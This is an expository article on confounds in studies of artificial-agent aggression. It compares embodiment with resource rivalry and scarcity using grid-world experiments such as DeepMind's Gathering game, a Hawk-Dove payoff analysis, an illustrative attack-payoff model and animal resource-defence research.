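# Resource rivalry and scarcity as confounds of embodiment in studies of agent aggression

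## What are embodiment, rivalry and scarcity, and why do they tend to arrive together?

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents have a body, meaning that they control a robot or a figure (an avatar) that moves around a simulated world. Others have no location in their task and only exchange messages, make choices or call software. Studies that report aggression among artificial agents, meaning actions that harm or remove another agent, have usually involved agents that had bodies and were also competing for things that one of them could take from another. This makes it hard to tell whether the bodies or the competition led to the aggression.

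Suppose two avatars share a small grid where apples grow. Each apple is worth a point to the avatar that eats it, each avatar can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other, and both soon start firing. Suppose also that two chatbots read the same text file and answer a question about it without any conflict. The avatars have bodies and the chatbots don't, but the cases differ in at least two other ways. An apple eaten by one avatar is gone for the other, while the file remains available to both chatbots. The avatars also have a weapon, while the chatbots have no action that could affect each other. The comparison therefore can't show which difference produced the fighting. Chatbots might also come into conflict if they shared a small allowance of calls to a paid service and could cut off each other's access, and avatars might not fight if they had more apples than they could eat.

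The resources here are a possible confounder, meaning a factor that varies with the supposed cause, is not produced by it, and affects the outcome. Suppose a survey finds more lung cancer among people who drink a lot of coffee. If they also smoke more, smoking may account for the whole difference, so the survey should compare them with people who don't drink coffee but smoke as much. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) compare several definitions and settle on a stricter one. The factor must be in place before the exposure (here, the coffee), and it must belong to some minimally sufficient adjustment set, which is a set of factors that removes the bias when an analyst adjusts for all of them but not when any is left out. They call a variable a "surrogate confounder" if it can reduce the bias but never helps to eliminate it, as owning a lighter might in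 the coffee survey. The number of apples on a map is plausibly another surrogate, since it only roughly tracks how hard the avatars have to compete, which also depends on how many avatars there are and how fast they eat.

### The parts of a body

Embodiment means having a location in a physical or simulated space, sensing from that location, and acting through a body that others can obstruct or harm. A designer can include some of these properties without the others.

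Location and local sensing are the most common features of embodiment. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) places teams of five language-model agents, run by current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two grid worlds. Each agent occupies a cell, faces a direction, and sees an 11-by-11 window, most of it ahead. It learns nothing about what happens outside that window. A body can also take up space. In *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin et al., 2026), whose world is modelled on the party game *Among Us*, agents cannot pass through one another or closed doors.

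Vulnerability, meaning that others can damage or disable the body, varies widely in severity. In OpenHarvest, the apple-picking world of Guo and colleagues, a beam sends its victim back to a starting point. The version of the Cleanup game in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) is harsher. An agent that is hit loses 50 points, when an apple earns only one, and is removed for 25 steps. In SocialGrid, agents playing "impostors" can eliminate the others outright.

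Upkeep is the part of embodiment that grid worlds most often leave out. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that a body in the full sense drifts towards breakdown unless the agent keeps maintaining it, and that some breakdowns are permanent. One of their examples is a simulated agent that has to collect a resource to keep its eyesight sharp. Apples in OpenHarvest are only points, and an avatar that eats none can still see and walk as well as before. An avatar may therefore compete hard for apples without needing them as a robot needs electricity, so findings about avatars may not apply to robots.

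Authors disagree about whether such an avatar is embodied. Shindo and colleagues call their avatars embodied because the avatars observe locally and their actions change a shared world, unlike "disembodied text simulations". The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, also treats both simulated and physically deployed agents as embodied. Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents*, restrict the term to machines such as robotic arms and unmanned vehicles, but acknowledge that other authors include virtual agents. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. The most permissive of these definitions is "structural coupling", one of the types of embodiment that *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) distinguishes.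 It requires only that a system and its environment can disturb each other, so a chatbot that edits files would arguably qualify.

The broad usage, which includes avatars, seems more useful for studying aggression because an avatar can get in the way and be hit, which makes a physical fight possible. Christov-Moore and colleagues take a compatible, graded view. They grant ordinary simulated learning agents "a formal level of embodiment" and place living organisms at the far end of the scale. The narrow usage does preserve one important difference. A simulated episode restarts easily from a saved state, but *Physical AI* points out that a damaged component may not be repairable, so an avatar that returns after 25 steps has risked much less than a robot would.

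### Rival, depletable, scarce, excludable

A resource is rival when one agent's use leaves less for the others, and non-rival when all can use it at once without loss. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, call this property subtractability and distinguish it from excludability, which is how easy it is to keep others from using the resource. Together the two properties define four kinds of good. A doughnut is rival and excludable. An irrigation system is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is rival but hard to exclude people from. A country club is excludable, but one member's visit takes little from another's. A sunset is neither rival nor excludable. Hess and Ostrom stress that both properties are matters of degree. A road or a web server behaves like a non-rival good until it has enough users to slow it down.

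The stock of a depletable resource shrinks with use and may or may not grow back. In OpenHarvest, a picked apple regrows only while other apples remain nearby, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare. Apples and parking spaces are both rival, but parking in a space does not use it up.

Scarcity depends on both the supply of a resource and how much the agents present could consume. If an orchard yields *s* apples in some period and each of *n* avatars could eat *d* of them, apples are scarce when *s* is less than *n* × *d*. Ten apples are enough for two avatars that could eat four each, but too few for four such avatars. Adding the two avatars makes apples scarce, but each apple is just as rival as before.

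Rivalry and scarcity can each occur without the other, though writers often conflate them. The apples in the two-avatar orchard are rival but plentiful. In OpenCleanup, the second world of Guo and colleagues, knowledge of the rules is scarce but non-rival. Apples grow there only if agents clean a polluted river, and the agents must discover which ordered pair of tools removes which kind of waste. There are 57,657,600 possible sets of rules, and the agents start without knowing which one is in force. This knowledge is valuable, but an agent that works out a pair of tools leaves the others no less able to do the same. Driving that agent away would not help the others find the right pair, whereas driving a rival away from the last apple on a tree can determine whether an agent eats.

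The table applies these distinctions to eight resources that artificial agents use. An API quota is the number of calls that a provider lets an account make to its software in a given period. A file lock is the right to change a file, which only one program can hold at a time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

| Resource | Rival? | Depletable? | How others lose access | When it is scarce |
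|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples on a grid | Yes | Yes; may regrow | A rival eats first, or removes the competitor | Avatars could eat more than grows |
| Floor space | Yes, if bodies are solid | No | A rival stands in the way | Crowded maps, narrow passages |
| Charging slot | Yes, while occupied | No | A rival stays plugged in | More robots need charge than there are slots |
| GPU memory | Yes | No; freed when a job ends | A rival reserves it, or ends the other's job | Jobs need more than the chip holds |
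| API quota | Yes, if agents share an account | Yes; renews each period | A rival spends it, or revokes a key | Planned calls exceed the limit |
| File lock | Yes | No | The holder does not release it | Many programs need to write at once |
| Readable dataset | No | No | The owner withholds permission | Few agents have permission |
| Copy of model weights | No | No | The owner withholds the files or a licence | The developer has not released them |

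Five of the eight are digital, and three of those five are rival. Hess and Ostrom's distinction between an artifact and the facility that stores it and makes it available helps explain why. Many users can open a digital file at once, but Hess and Ostrom list mainframe computers and the Internet among common-pool resources, which can be congested or overused. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to the ingredients of AI. Data are non-rival in copying and weights are non-rival once released, while energy is plainly rival and computing power is "the most clearly rival" layer and is also easy to meter and deny. An agent therefore has little to compete for when it only reads its copy of a dataset, but may have a good deal to compete for if it must process the dataset on a shared chip.

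The API row also shows that rivalry can depend on the experimenter's setup. Two agents compete for calls if they share an account but not if they have separate ones, and their embodiment is the same in both cases.

### Weapons, and why everything comes in one package

Who can exclude others from a resource is critical for aggression, but calling the resource excludable does not specify this. A means of exclusion is any action one agent can take to keep another from a resource, such as tagging, killing or locking out. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) describes a trained AI model as non-rival but excludable, through licences, subscription fees and access controls. These all belong to the model's owner, so two chatbots that use the model cannot use them against each other.

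This third factor accompanies embodiment at least as reliably as rivalry does, and it can determine an experiment's result in advance. If researchers measure aggression by how often agents fire a beam, agents without a beam will score zero however desperate their situation. The chatbots in the opening example are in this position, so their lack of aggression is not evidence of a peaceful disposition.

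OpenHarvest combines embodiment, rivalry and scarcity. At each step an agent chooses among eight actions: four moves, two turns, staying put, and a zap. The agents cannot talk to one another, which leaves few ways to influence a neighbour besides eating its apples or firing at it. Guo and colleagues print one agent's situation forty steps into a game. By then it had eaten five apples and carried out a plan to zap a rival's cell, and two rivals had between them sent it back to a starting point three times. One record is not enough to establish how common such attacks are. Even if they are common, a reader could not tell whether they result from the bodies, the dwindling apples or the beam, because all three are present for every agent.

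Embodiment, rivalry and scarcity tend to arrive together partly because solid bodies make floor space rival, which is the best reason to think that some rivalry belongs to embodiment itself. The larger reason is probably that designers inherit the combination from earlier games. Researchers built these worlds to study sequential social dilemmas, games played over many steps in which whole courses of behaviour, rather than single moves, count as cooperation or defection. Such games need a conflict of interest, and competition for apples on a grid is a convenient way to create one. The Gathering game in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo and colleagues, 2017) already combined a grid, a local view and a beam, and later designers have tended to extend existing games. OpenSocialJax, for instance, builds on the earlier games Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

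Work on agents without bodies often assumes that resources are not scarce. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that earns money online by selling code fixes and small software tools. They stipulate in a footnote that computation and energy are abundant, so running the model costs essentially nothing. This assumption is harmless in their argument, which is about intelligence, but in a study of aggression it would remove the resources that such agents are most likely to fight over. Real chatbots do share chips and electricity, but the experimenter typically pays for enough of both that the agents never reach the limit.

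Experiments by Shindo and colleagues incidentally show that embodiment, rivalry and scarcity need not arrive together. Their navigation test used seven agents with bodies but no impostors, so no agent could kill. Their full game has killing but no food to fight over. The reward scheme they provide for training agents gives an impostor 6 points per kill, compared with a bonus of 3 for a crew member who completes a long task, so an impostor trained on it would have a reason to attack even if nothing were scarce. They also built a route-finding aid to keep poor navigation from being mistaken for poor reasoning about other agents. With the aid, GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model they tested, went from completing about half of its tasks to completing all of them.

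## When does attacking a competitor pay?

An agent's reasons for attacking can change greatly while its body stays the same. The impostors in SocialGrid would earn points for each kill, but in most other worlds an attacker gains only what it can take or keep once its competitor is gone. That gain depends on whether the resource is rival and how much of it there is. Biologists have studied this question since the 1960s, and both their models and their experiments suggest that the gain does not simply grow as resources become scarcer.

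### One prize, two contestants

Many animals have weapons that could kill a rival of their own species but seldom use them that way. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tested whether such restraint could benefit the individual animal by simulating contests between animals that had identical fighting ability but followed different strategies. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. A "Hawk" made only dangerous moves, and stopped only when it was seriously injured or its opponent fled. Hawks lost an average of 19.5 points when they met each other. A "Mouse", which fled from any dangerous move, gained 19.5 points against a Hawk for the time and energy it saved. Natural selection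 would therefore not preserve a population of only Hawks.

The result depended on what a loser could expect afterwards. Maynard Smith and Price gave no penalty to an animal that retreated unhurt, because it might find a mate another day. If an animal lost 100 points for retreating, the same as for a serious injury, Hawk would become the best strategy. This might be the case for an animal that fights only once in its life. The animals would have no alternative to the prize in front of them, though their weapons would be no more dangerous than before.

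In the version of the better-known Hawk-Dove game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two individuals compete for a resource worth *V*. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of an injury that lowers its payoff by *C*, while two Doves split the resource. The middle column of the table gives the average payoffs. The right-hand column, which is not part of the standard game, applies the same rules to a non-rival prize, such as a file that both can read.

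| Meeting | Payoff with a rival prize | Payoff when both can have the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk meets Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* − *C*/2 |
| Hawk meets Dove | *V* | *V* |
| Dove meets Hawk | 0 | *V* |
| Dove meets Dove | *V*/2 | *V* |

With a rival prize, attacking a Dove yields *V* instead of *V*/2. If the prize is worth more than *C*, the loss from an injury, Hawk is the better choice against any opponent. If it is worth less, attacking is better against Doves but not against Hawks, so a population settles at a mixture. If *p* is the share of Hawks, a Hawk gets *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* on average and a Dove gets (1 − *p*)*V*/2, and these are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. With a prize worth 4 and an injury loss of 10, 40% of the population plays Hawk and 16% of meetings are fights between two Hawks. If the prize becomes worth 8, these figures rise to 80% and 64%, although the contestants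 are no stronger and their injuries no worse.

With a non-rival prize, a Hawk gets no more from a Dove than another Dove would, and it loses *C*/2 on average whenever it meets a Hawk. Attacking therefore gains nothing and sometimes brings a loss. This assumes that a Dove can retreat and still use the prize. If attackers could lock their victims out, a Dove would get nothing from meeting a Hawk, and fighting back would be worthwhile when *V* is greater than *C*. Even then, nobody would gain by starting the conflict, because the attacker could have had the whole prize anyway.

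Scarcity plausibly affects *V*, although it is not an explicit part of the game. An apple is worth more to an avatar that has no other tree to go to, but a scarce supply also means that there is less to win, so fighting may not increase steadily with scarcity.

### What happens as the supply shrinks

The following model is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. Two identical avatars share a patch that yields *s* apples per step on average, and neither can harvest more than *h* per step. If they share equally, each gets the smaller of *h* and *s*/2, written min(*h*, *s*/2). An avatar on its own gets min(*h*, *s*). Either avatar can remove the other for *N* steps, but only after spending *k* steps aiming, during which it harvests nothing. It also pays a fixed cost *e*, which might be a penalty for firing or the risk that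 the victim fires back. The net gain from an attack is:

*N*[min(*h*, *s*) − min(*h*, *s*/2)] − *k* · min(*h*, *s*/2) − *e*

Suppose that *h* is 0.2, *k* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and *N* is 25, the number of steps for which a hit removes an agent in the version of Cleanup described earlier. At a supply of 0.2, each avatar harvests 0.1 apples per step while sharing and 0.2 alone, so the attacker gains an extra 2.5 apples over 25 steps alone. Subtracting the 0.5 it failed to harvest while aiming and the fixed cost of 0.5 leaves a net gain of 1.5. The table gives the same calculation for other supply levels, and for a non-rival resource that each avatar can harvest at the full rate min(*h*, *s*) whether or not the other is there.

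| Supply per step (*s*) | Harvest each when sharing | Harvest when alone | Net gain, rival resource | Net gain, non-rival resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Attacking produces a net gain only when the supply *s* is between 0.05 and 0.3. Up to *s* = *h*, the gain is (*N* − *k*)*s*/2 − *e*, or 10*s* − 0.5 with these numbers, which is negative below 0.05 because the victim's share is too small to make up for the loss *e* from attacking. Between *h* and 2*h*, the gain is *Nh* − (*N* + *k*)*s*/2 − *e*, or 4.5 − 15*s*, which is negative above 0.3 because the attacker already eats nearly as much as it can and has little use for the victim's share. The gain peaks at *s* = *h*, where one avatar could eat the entire supply.

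Apples are scarce in this model whenever supply is below 0.4, since the two avatars could eat 0.2 each. Attacking leaves the attacker worse off when scarcity is mild (0.3 to 0.4) or extreme (below 0.05). When the resource is non-rival, attacking leaves the attacker worse off at every level of supply. The rival and non-rival columns are the same at 0.4 because rivalry gives no reason to attack when there is enough for everyone.

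Hassani-Mahmooei and Parris (2012), in *Why might climate change not cause conflict?*, found a similar gap under mild scarcity in a much more elaborate simulation. Their agents divide their effort among producing goods, robbing their neighbours and protecting themselves, so they rob without aiming a weapon. Mild scarcity tended not to push them into conflict, partly because robbery brought in less and partly because potential victims protected themselves more.

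The lower threshold in the two-avatar model depends heavily on the fixed cost, *e*. If firing uses up only time, *e* is zero and attacking is worthwhile at any supply above zero and below a third of an apple per step, though the gain shrinks as the supply does. Grid worlds differ in whether they penalize firing, so in some of them attacking may remain worthwhile however scarce apples become.

The lower threshold can also disappear if an agent needs food to survive. At a supply of 0.04, an avatar that shares harvests 0.6 apples over the 30 steps of aiming and removal, and one that attacks harvests 1.0. If an avatar shuts down permanently if it harvests less than 0.8 apples in that time, it can survive only by attacking, provided that the fixed penalty for attacking comes out of its score and not its food. Most grid-world avatars have no such needs, as explained above, but robots and animals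 do.

Attacking also benefits the attacker less when there are more avatars, because the remaining competitors get part of the food that removing one frees up. With three avatars and the other numbers unchanged, attacking is worthwhile only at supplies between 0.2 and 0.45. With four, the attacker breaks even at best, and with five or more it loses at every supply. A researcher who makes apples scarce by adding avatars therefore also reduces the benefit of each attack, and could see less aggression for that reason.

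These calculations leave out an attack's effect on later behaviour. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, modelled an owner that loses an amount *T* to a thief it leaves alone and a smaller amount *S* to a thief it attacks. In a single encounter, attacking benefits the owner if the amount saved, *T* − *S*, is greater than what it loses by fighting. But if thieves can tell which owners are aggressive and learn to avoid them, being aggressive also prevents future thefts. Hinsch and Komdeur showed that aggression could then evolve even when attacking saved nothing from the current thief. Agents that meet repeatedly and can recognise one another might therefore fight at levels of supply where a single attack would leave the attacker worse off.

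Agents may not attack a competitor even when they would gain from it. A learning agent has to discover the advantage by trial and error, as agents in the Gathering game sometimes do when they learn to tag their rivals. A language model may not be pursuing the payoff.

### Evidence from animals

Resource-defence theory, the part of behavioural ecology that deals with when animals gain by keeping others away from food, mates or nest sites, contains a similar argument. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, Brown (1964) proposed that natural selection favours fighting over a resource when it is scarce relative to the number of animals using it and an individual can defend it without using too much time and energy or taking too much risk. Brandt's cormorants defend a few feet around their nests but not the sea where they fish, because no bird could keep others out of it,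 however scarce fish became. Male sage grouse fight over display sites and mates rather than food. A male might be physically able to defend a food supply for its young, but food is plentiful in the breeding season, so the effort would be wasted.

Later biologists described a hump-shaped relationship, with defence peaking at intermediate food abundance. Oldfield, Harris and Hofmann (2015), in *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway*, describe two thresholds. Below the lower one, an animal gains too little food to make driving others away worthwhile. Above the upper one, food is so plentiful that defending it brings no benefit. Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014), in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, cite Grant and others for the predicted peak. They explain that when food is sparse, an animal needs an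 area too large to clear of intruders efficiently. The two-avatar model has no area to patrol, so it produces a similar curve for a partly different reason.

Not all theorists expect a hump. In *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003) note that game-theoretic models predict a steady decline in aggression as food becomes more abundant. They built a model to see whether the two approaches could be reconciled, and it also predicted a decline as clumps of food became more common. One likely reason for the disagreement is that "less food" can mean fewer clumps or smaller ones. When clumps become fewer but stay the same size, winning one is still worth a fight, but when each clump shrinks, so does the reward for winning it. Halving the number of apples in an experiment could therefore give different results from halving the points per apple.

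The clearest experimental support for the idea that fighting peaks at an intermediate amount of food comes from fruit flies. In *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila*, Lim, Eyjólfsdóttir and colleagues (2014) put pairs of males in an arena for 20 minutes with one of 13 amounts of food and counted their lunges at each other. Lunges increased as the food patch grew to 707 square millimetres, then gradually decreased as it grew to 2,376. To test whether the decrease occurred because larger patches were harder to defend, the researchers diluted the food in the largest patch to 30%, so that it held about as much nutrition as the 707-square-millimetre patch. Fighting returned to the level seen on the smaller patch, which suggests that the flies were responding to the amount of food and not to its area.

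Lim and colleagues also checked whether food caused fights only by bringing the flies together. They covered the whole floor with food, so the flies had no patch to gather on. The flies still lunged more than on a floor without food, although they spent no more time close to each other. This is good evidence that a resource can affect aggression without changing how often bodies meet.

These results match the two-avatar model only loosely. Fighting varied so much between pairs that few comparisons between amounts of food remained significant after statistical correction, although the drop in fighting between 707 and 2,376 square millimetres of food did. The researchers could not explain why fighting kept increasing until the patch was 30 millimetres across, when a fly is only about 2.5 millimetres long. A patch that size presumably holds far more than two flies can eat in 20 minutes, whereas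 the avatars' gain peaks when one of them could eat everything. Food also attracts females looking for a place to lay eggs, so the males may have been competing for mates as well as food.

Field evidence from coral reefs fits the lower half of the hump. In *Terrestrial invasive species alter marine vertebrate behaviour*, Gunn, Benkwitt and colleagues (2023) observed aggression in 57 damselfish around ten islands in the Chagos Archipelago. Five islands had large seabird colonies, whose droppings enrich the algae that the fish eat. On the other five, invasive rats had greatly reduced the number of seabirds. Fish with richer algae spent more time on aggression, with an estimated 85% probability that the difference was real, although the 95% interval included zero. Fish with more algae in their territories also tended to be more aggressive, but only near the seabird islands. Gunn and colleagues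 interpret the lack of this pattern near the rat-infested islands as a sign that the food there was too poor to be worth fighting for. The rats arrived in the 1700s, so the two groups of fish may also have evolved different levels of aggression.

Rousseu and colleagues found no such pattern in hummingbirds. They set up 45 nectar feeders over 44 hectares in Quebec and used electronic tags to record every visit by marked birds. In one of the three seasons, they raised the sugar concentration from 20% to 35% at 15 feeders each week. They measured defence indirectly, by how much other males' visits to a feeder fell when one male concentrated its own visits there. Neither richer nectar nor more competitors had a detectable effect on this measure. The result is still compatible with the hump, since each feeder could hold 455 millilitres and a bird may have found plenty at either concentration.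 We can learn little from comparing two levels without knowing where they lie on the curve.

Experiments on hunger vary animals' need for food rather than the supply, so their results need not conflict with the hump. Edmunds, Wigby and Perry (2021), in *‘Hangry’ Drosophila*, deprived male flies of food for between zero and 144 hours and then watched 265 pairs on a small patch of food, which held the same amount for every pair. Aggression tended to rise with deprivation, with no peak in the middle, and pairs deprived for 48 hours or more were significantly more aggressive than fully fed ones. In the two-avatar model, doubling the value of each apple lowers the bottom threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 and raises the top one slightly, so hungrier avatars should attack over a wider range of supply. Hungry flies also spent more time on the patch, and Edmunds and colleagues suggest that the resulting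 closeness explains part of the increase in aggression. If so, scarcity was acting partly through the positions of bodies, unlike in the experiment with food all over the floor.

Hunger does not always increase fighting. *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene* reports that 24 hours without food made both wing threats and fencing less frequent in flies. Its explanation is that hunger can make fighting more harmful to a fly as well as making food more valuable.

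Whether a hump appears at all can depend on how the resource is laid out. In *Population density resource patterning and territoriality* (1981), male pygmy sunfish in aquaria held territories at every population density when their prey was always in a central clump, but only at intermediate density when the prey was scattered at random. Hinsch, Pen and Komdeur (2012), in *Evolution of defense against depletion of local food resources*, found that aggression depended even more on such details in a simulation that started with peaceful foragers. Eaten food reappeared elsewhere, which kept the total supply constant, so the foragers competed only by using up the food near them. Letting losers control how far they fled eliminated or sharply reduced aggression where food was patchy but increased it where food was evenly spread, even though the total supply was the same in both cases.

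### Why studies at different supplies can disagree

Greater scarcity therefore increases aggression over only part of the range. Suppose a team reduces the two avatars' supply from 0.4 to 0.2. Attacking goes from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 1.5, so avatars that follow the payoff start to fight, and the team concludes that scarcity causes aggression. A second team reduces the supply from 0.2 to 0.04, sees the fighting stop, and concludes the opposite. A third compares supplies of 0.1 and about 0.27, where the gain is 0.5 in both cases, and finds that scarcity has no effect. All three teams measure correctly, and their agents have the same bodies and weapon.

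The same problem affects comparisons between agents with and without bodies. Making resources scarce for both groups doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because one group may be near the peak while the other is below the lower threshold. Researchers need to report supply relative to what the agents could consume, how many agents share it, what the attacker loses by attacking, and how long the victim stays away. They also need to test more than two levels of supply, since both a hump and a straight line can fit two points.

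## What did the Gathering game vary, and what did it find?

The best-known evidence that scarcity makes learning agents aggressive comes from the Gathering game, which DeepMind researchers introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a victim stayed out of the game, but gave every agent the same kind of body, so their results provide much more evidence about scarcity than about embodiment.

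### The rules and the two quantities

Two avatars share a small grid where apples grow. Each sees a window 21 squares wide that reaches 15 squares ahead. At each step it can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a straight beam. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, and the apple then disappears for a fixed number of steps. Two hits from the beam remove an avatar from the game for a while. Neither avatar gains or loses points from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

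The avatars learned by trial and error, using a method called deep Q-learning. A small neural network, by default with two hidden layers of 32 units, estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring. When action *a* in situation *s* earned reward *r* and led to situation *s′*, training moved the estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) closer to:

*r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

The second term is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, multiplied by a discount factor *γ* that makes later rewards count for less. At the default of 0.99, an apple collected 25 steps from now is worth about 78% of one collected immediately. The two avatars were independent learners. Each treated its rival as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the rival was learning. Training ran for 40 million steps.

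Leibo and colleagues controlled the abundance of apples by varying how many steps a collected apple took to reappear. If apples grow in *A* places and take *N*<sub>apple</sub> steps to return, the avatars can collect at most about *A*/*N*<sub>apple</sub> apples per step in the long run. Doubling the respawn time halves that limit without changing where apples grow or what they are worth. The researchers also varied how many steps a victim stayed out of the game, which they called the cost of conflict.

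The measure of aggression was the number of times agents fired, divided by the time both were in play. The division corrects for periods when there was nobody to shoot at. However, the measure treats hits and misses alike, and it could mislead if the count included shots fired while the rival was away, because longer removals would then raise the rate even for agents that fired aimlessly.

### More firing when apples were scarce

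Agents became highly aggressive when apples returned slowly or a victim stayed away for a long time. They fired less when apples were abundant and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always increased. A graph in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), the team's summary for general readers, shows aggression rising with scarcity, without the peak in the middle that some biologists expect. The two-avatar payoff model also predicts no lower threshold here if the victim stays away for longer than the attacker spends aiming, because the attacker loses only time by firing.

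When apples were very abundant, agents did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues explain that apples reappeared faster than one avatar could collect them, so agents had no reason to remove a competitor. In the payoff model, the benefit of removing a competitor disappears completely only when there is enough for both avatars.

The effect of longer removals is harder to interpret because they raise both the victim's loss and the attacker's gain. In the payoff model's example with a supply of 0.2 apples per step, doubling the removal from 25 steps to 50 raises both from 2.5 apples to 5. The term "cost of conflict" describes only the victim's loss. The attacker's larger gain is probably the main reason that agents fired more, but an agent with more to lose might also have learned to shoot first. Researchers could separate these explanations by stopping apples from growing while a victim was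 away. The victim would still lose time in the game, but the attacker would have little to collect.

### Why most of the dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues also tested whether Gathering had the structure of a social dilemma, in which each player is tempted to do something that leaves both worse off. Game theorists usually describe such dilemmas with four payoffs. Two players who cooperate each receive *R*, and two who defect each receive *P*. If only one defects, the defector receives *T* and the cooperator *S*. The game is a social dilemma if all of these conditions hold:

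- *R* > *P*, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- *R* > *S*, so mutual cooperation is better than being the only cooperator.
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.
- *T* > *R*, which gives players a reason to defect out of greed, or *P* > *S*, which gives them a reason to defect out of fear.

The table gives the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use to illustrate the three standard dilemmas.

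| Game | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Fear |

In a sequential social dilemma such as Gathering, these labels apply to policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions. The researchers called policies cooperative if agents learned them when apples were abundant and removals were short, and defecting if agents learned them when apples were scarce and removals were long. For each combination of respawn time and removal time, they paired policies of both kinds in full episodes and averaged the points to estimate *R*, *P*, *S* and *T*. The result is called an empirical payoff matrix because it comes from simulated play and not from the rules alone.

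Some combinations produced no dilemma, but most of the others produced a prisoner's dilemma. Greed was present because an avatar that removed a peaceful rival could take all the apples. Fear was present because two aggressive avatars tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful avatar facing an aggressive one had none.

These estimates may understate how much agents gained from aggression. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes experiments with a laser-tag game in which agents earned a point for each successful tag. When agents from separate training runs played each other, their combined reward was 34% to 72% lower than that of agents that had trained together, depending on the map. The loss was only 0.3% in a version of Gathering without tagging, so tagging skills, unlike apple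 collecting, evidently transferred poorly to unfamiliar opponents. In Leibo and colleagues' matrices, a cooperative policy and a defecting one had always trained in different environments, so the defector might have exploited a familiar rival more effectively.

### Firing is also a skill

Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, also fired the beam more readily. This is probably because firing brings no apples immediately, only a chance to collect more once the rival has gone. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an apple collected 25 steps later would be worth only about 7% of an immediate one, so an agent would have little reason to spend time aiming.

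Leibo and colleagues compared agents that could learn from a store of either 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps of past experience, and found that those with the larger store attacked less. They suggest that extra experience of the other agent's behaviour helped agents avoid the beam more than it helped them aim it.

The graph in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* shows that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive at every level of scarcity. An avatar can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it must line up with a moving target to hit the rival. The researchers conclude that aggression was harder to learn and needed a larger network.

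A low rate of beam use can therefore mean that an agent has little to gain from attacking or that it has not learned to aim. An agent without a body may not face the second problem. For example, a software agent that can revoke a competitor's access with one command does not have to hit a moving target. If it attacked more often than an avatar under equal scarcity, the reason might be that attacking was easier. A body could in this way reduce measured aggression, even if it also gave agents more to fight over. Network size could also confound comparisons between small networks that control avatars and large language models that exchange text.

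### What follows for embodiment

All the avatars in Gathering had a position, a limited view and a body that a beam could hit. The study therefore estimates the effect of scarcity on agents with one kind of embodiment, but it cannot estimate the effect of the embodiment itself. A medical trial that gave every patient the same drug and varied only their diets could likewise show an effect of diet but not of the drug.

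The experiment shows that scarcity affects aggression, which is one of the conditions for scarcity to be a confounder. This gives good reason to expect avatars short of apples to fight more than chatbots reading a shared file, even if embodiment has no effect.

The very abundant condition is the most informative about the role of bodies. The avatars could still get in each other's way and fire the beam, and an apple that one ate was still unavailable to the other. But apples returned so quickly that they were no longer rival in practice. Aggression disappeared, so vulnerable bodies and a beam were not enough to make these agents fight.

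Gathering has no group of agents without bodies, so it cannot show whether bodies contribute to fighting. Scarcity might cause much more fighting among agents with bodies than among agents without them, or it might cause the same amount in both groups.

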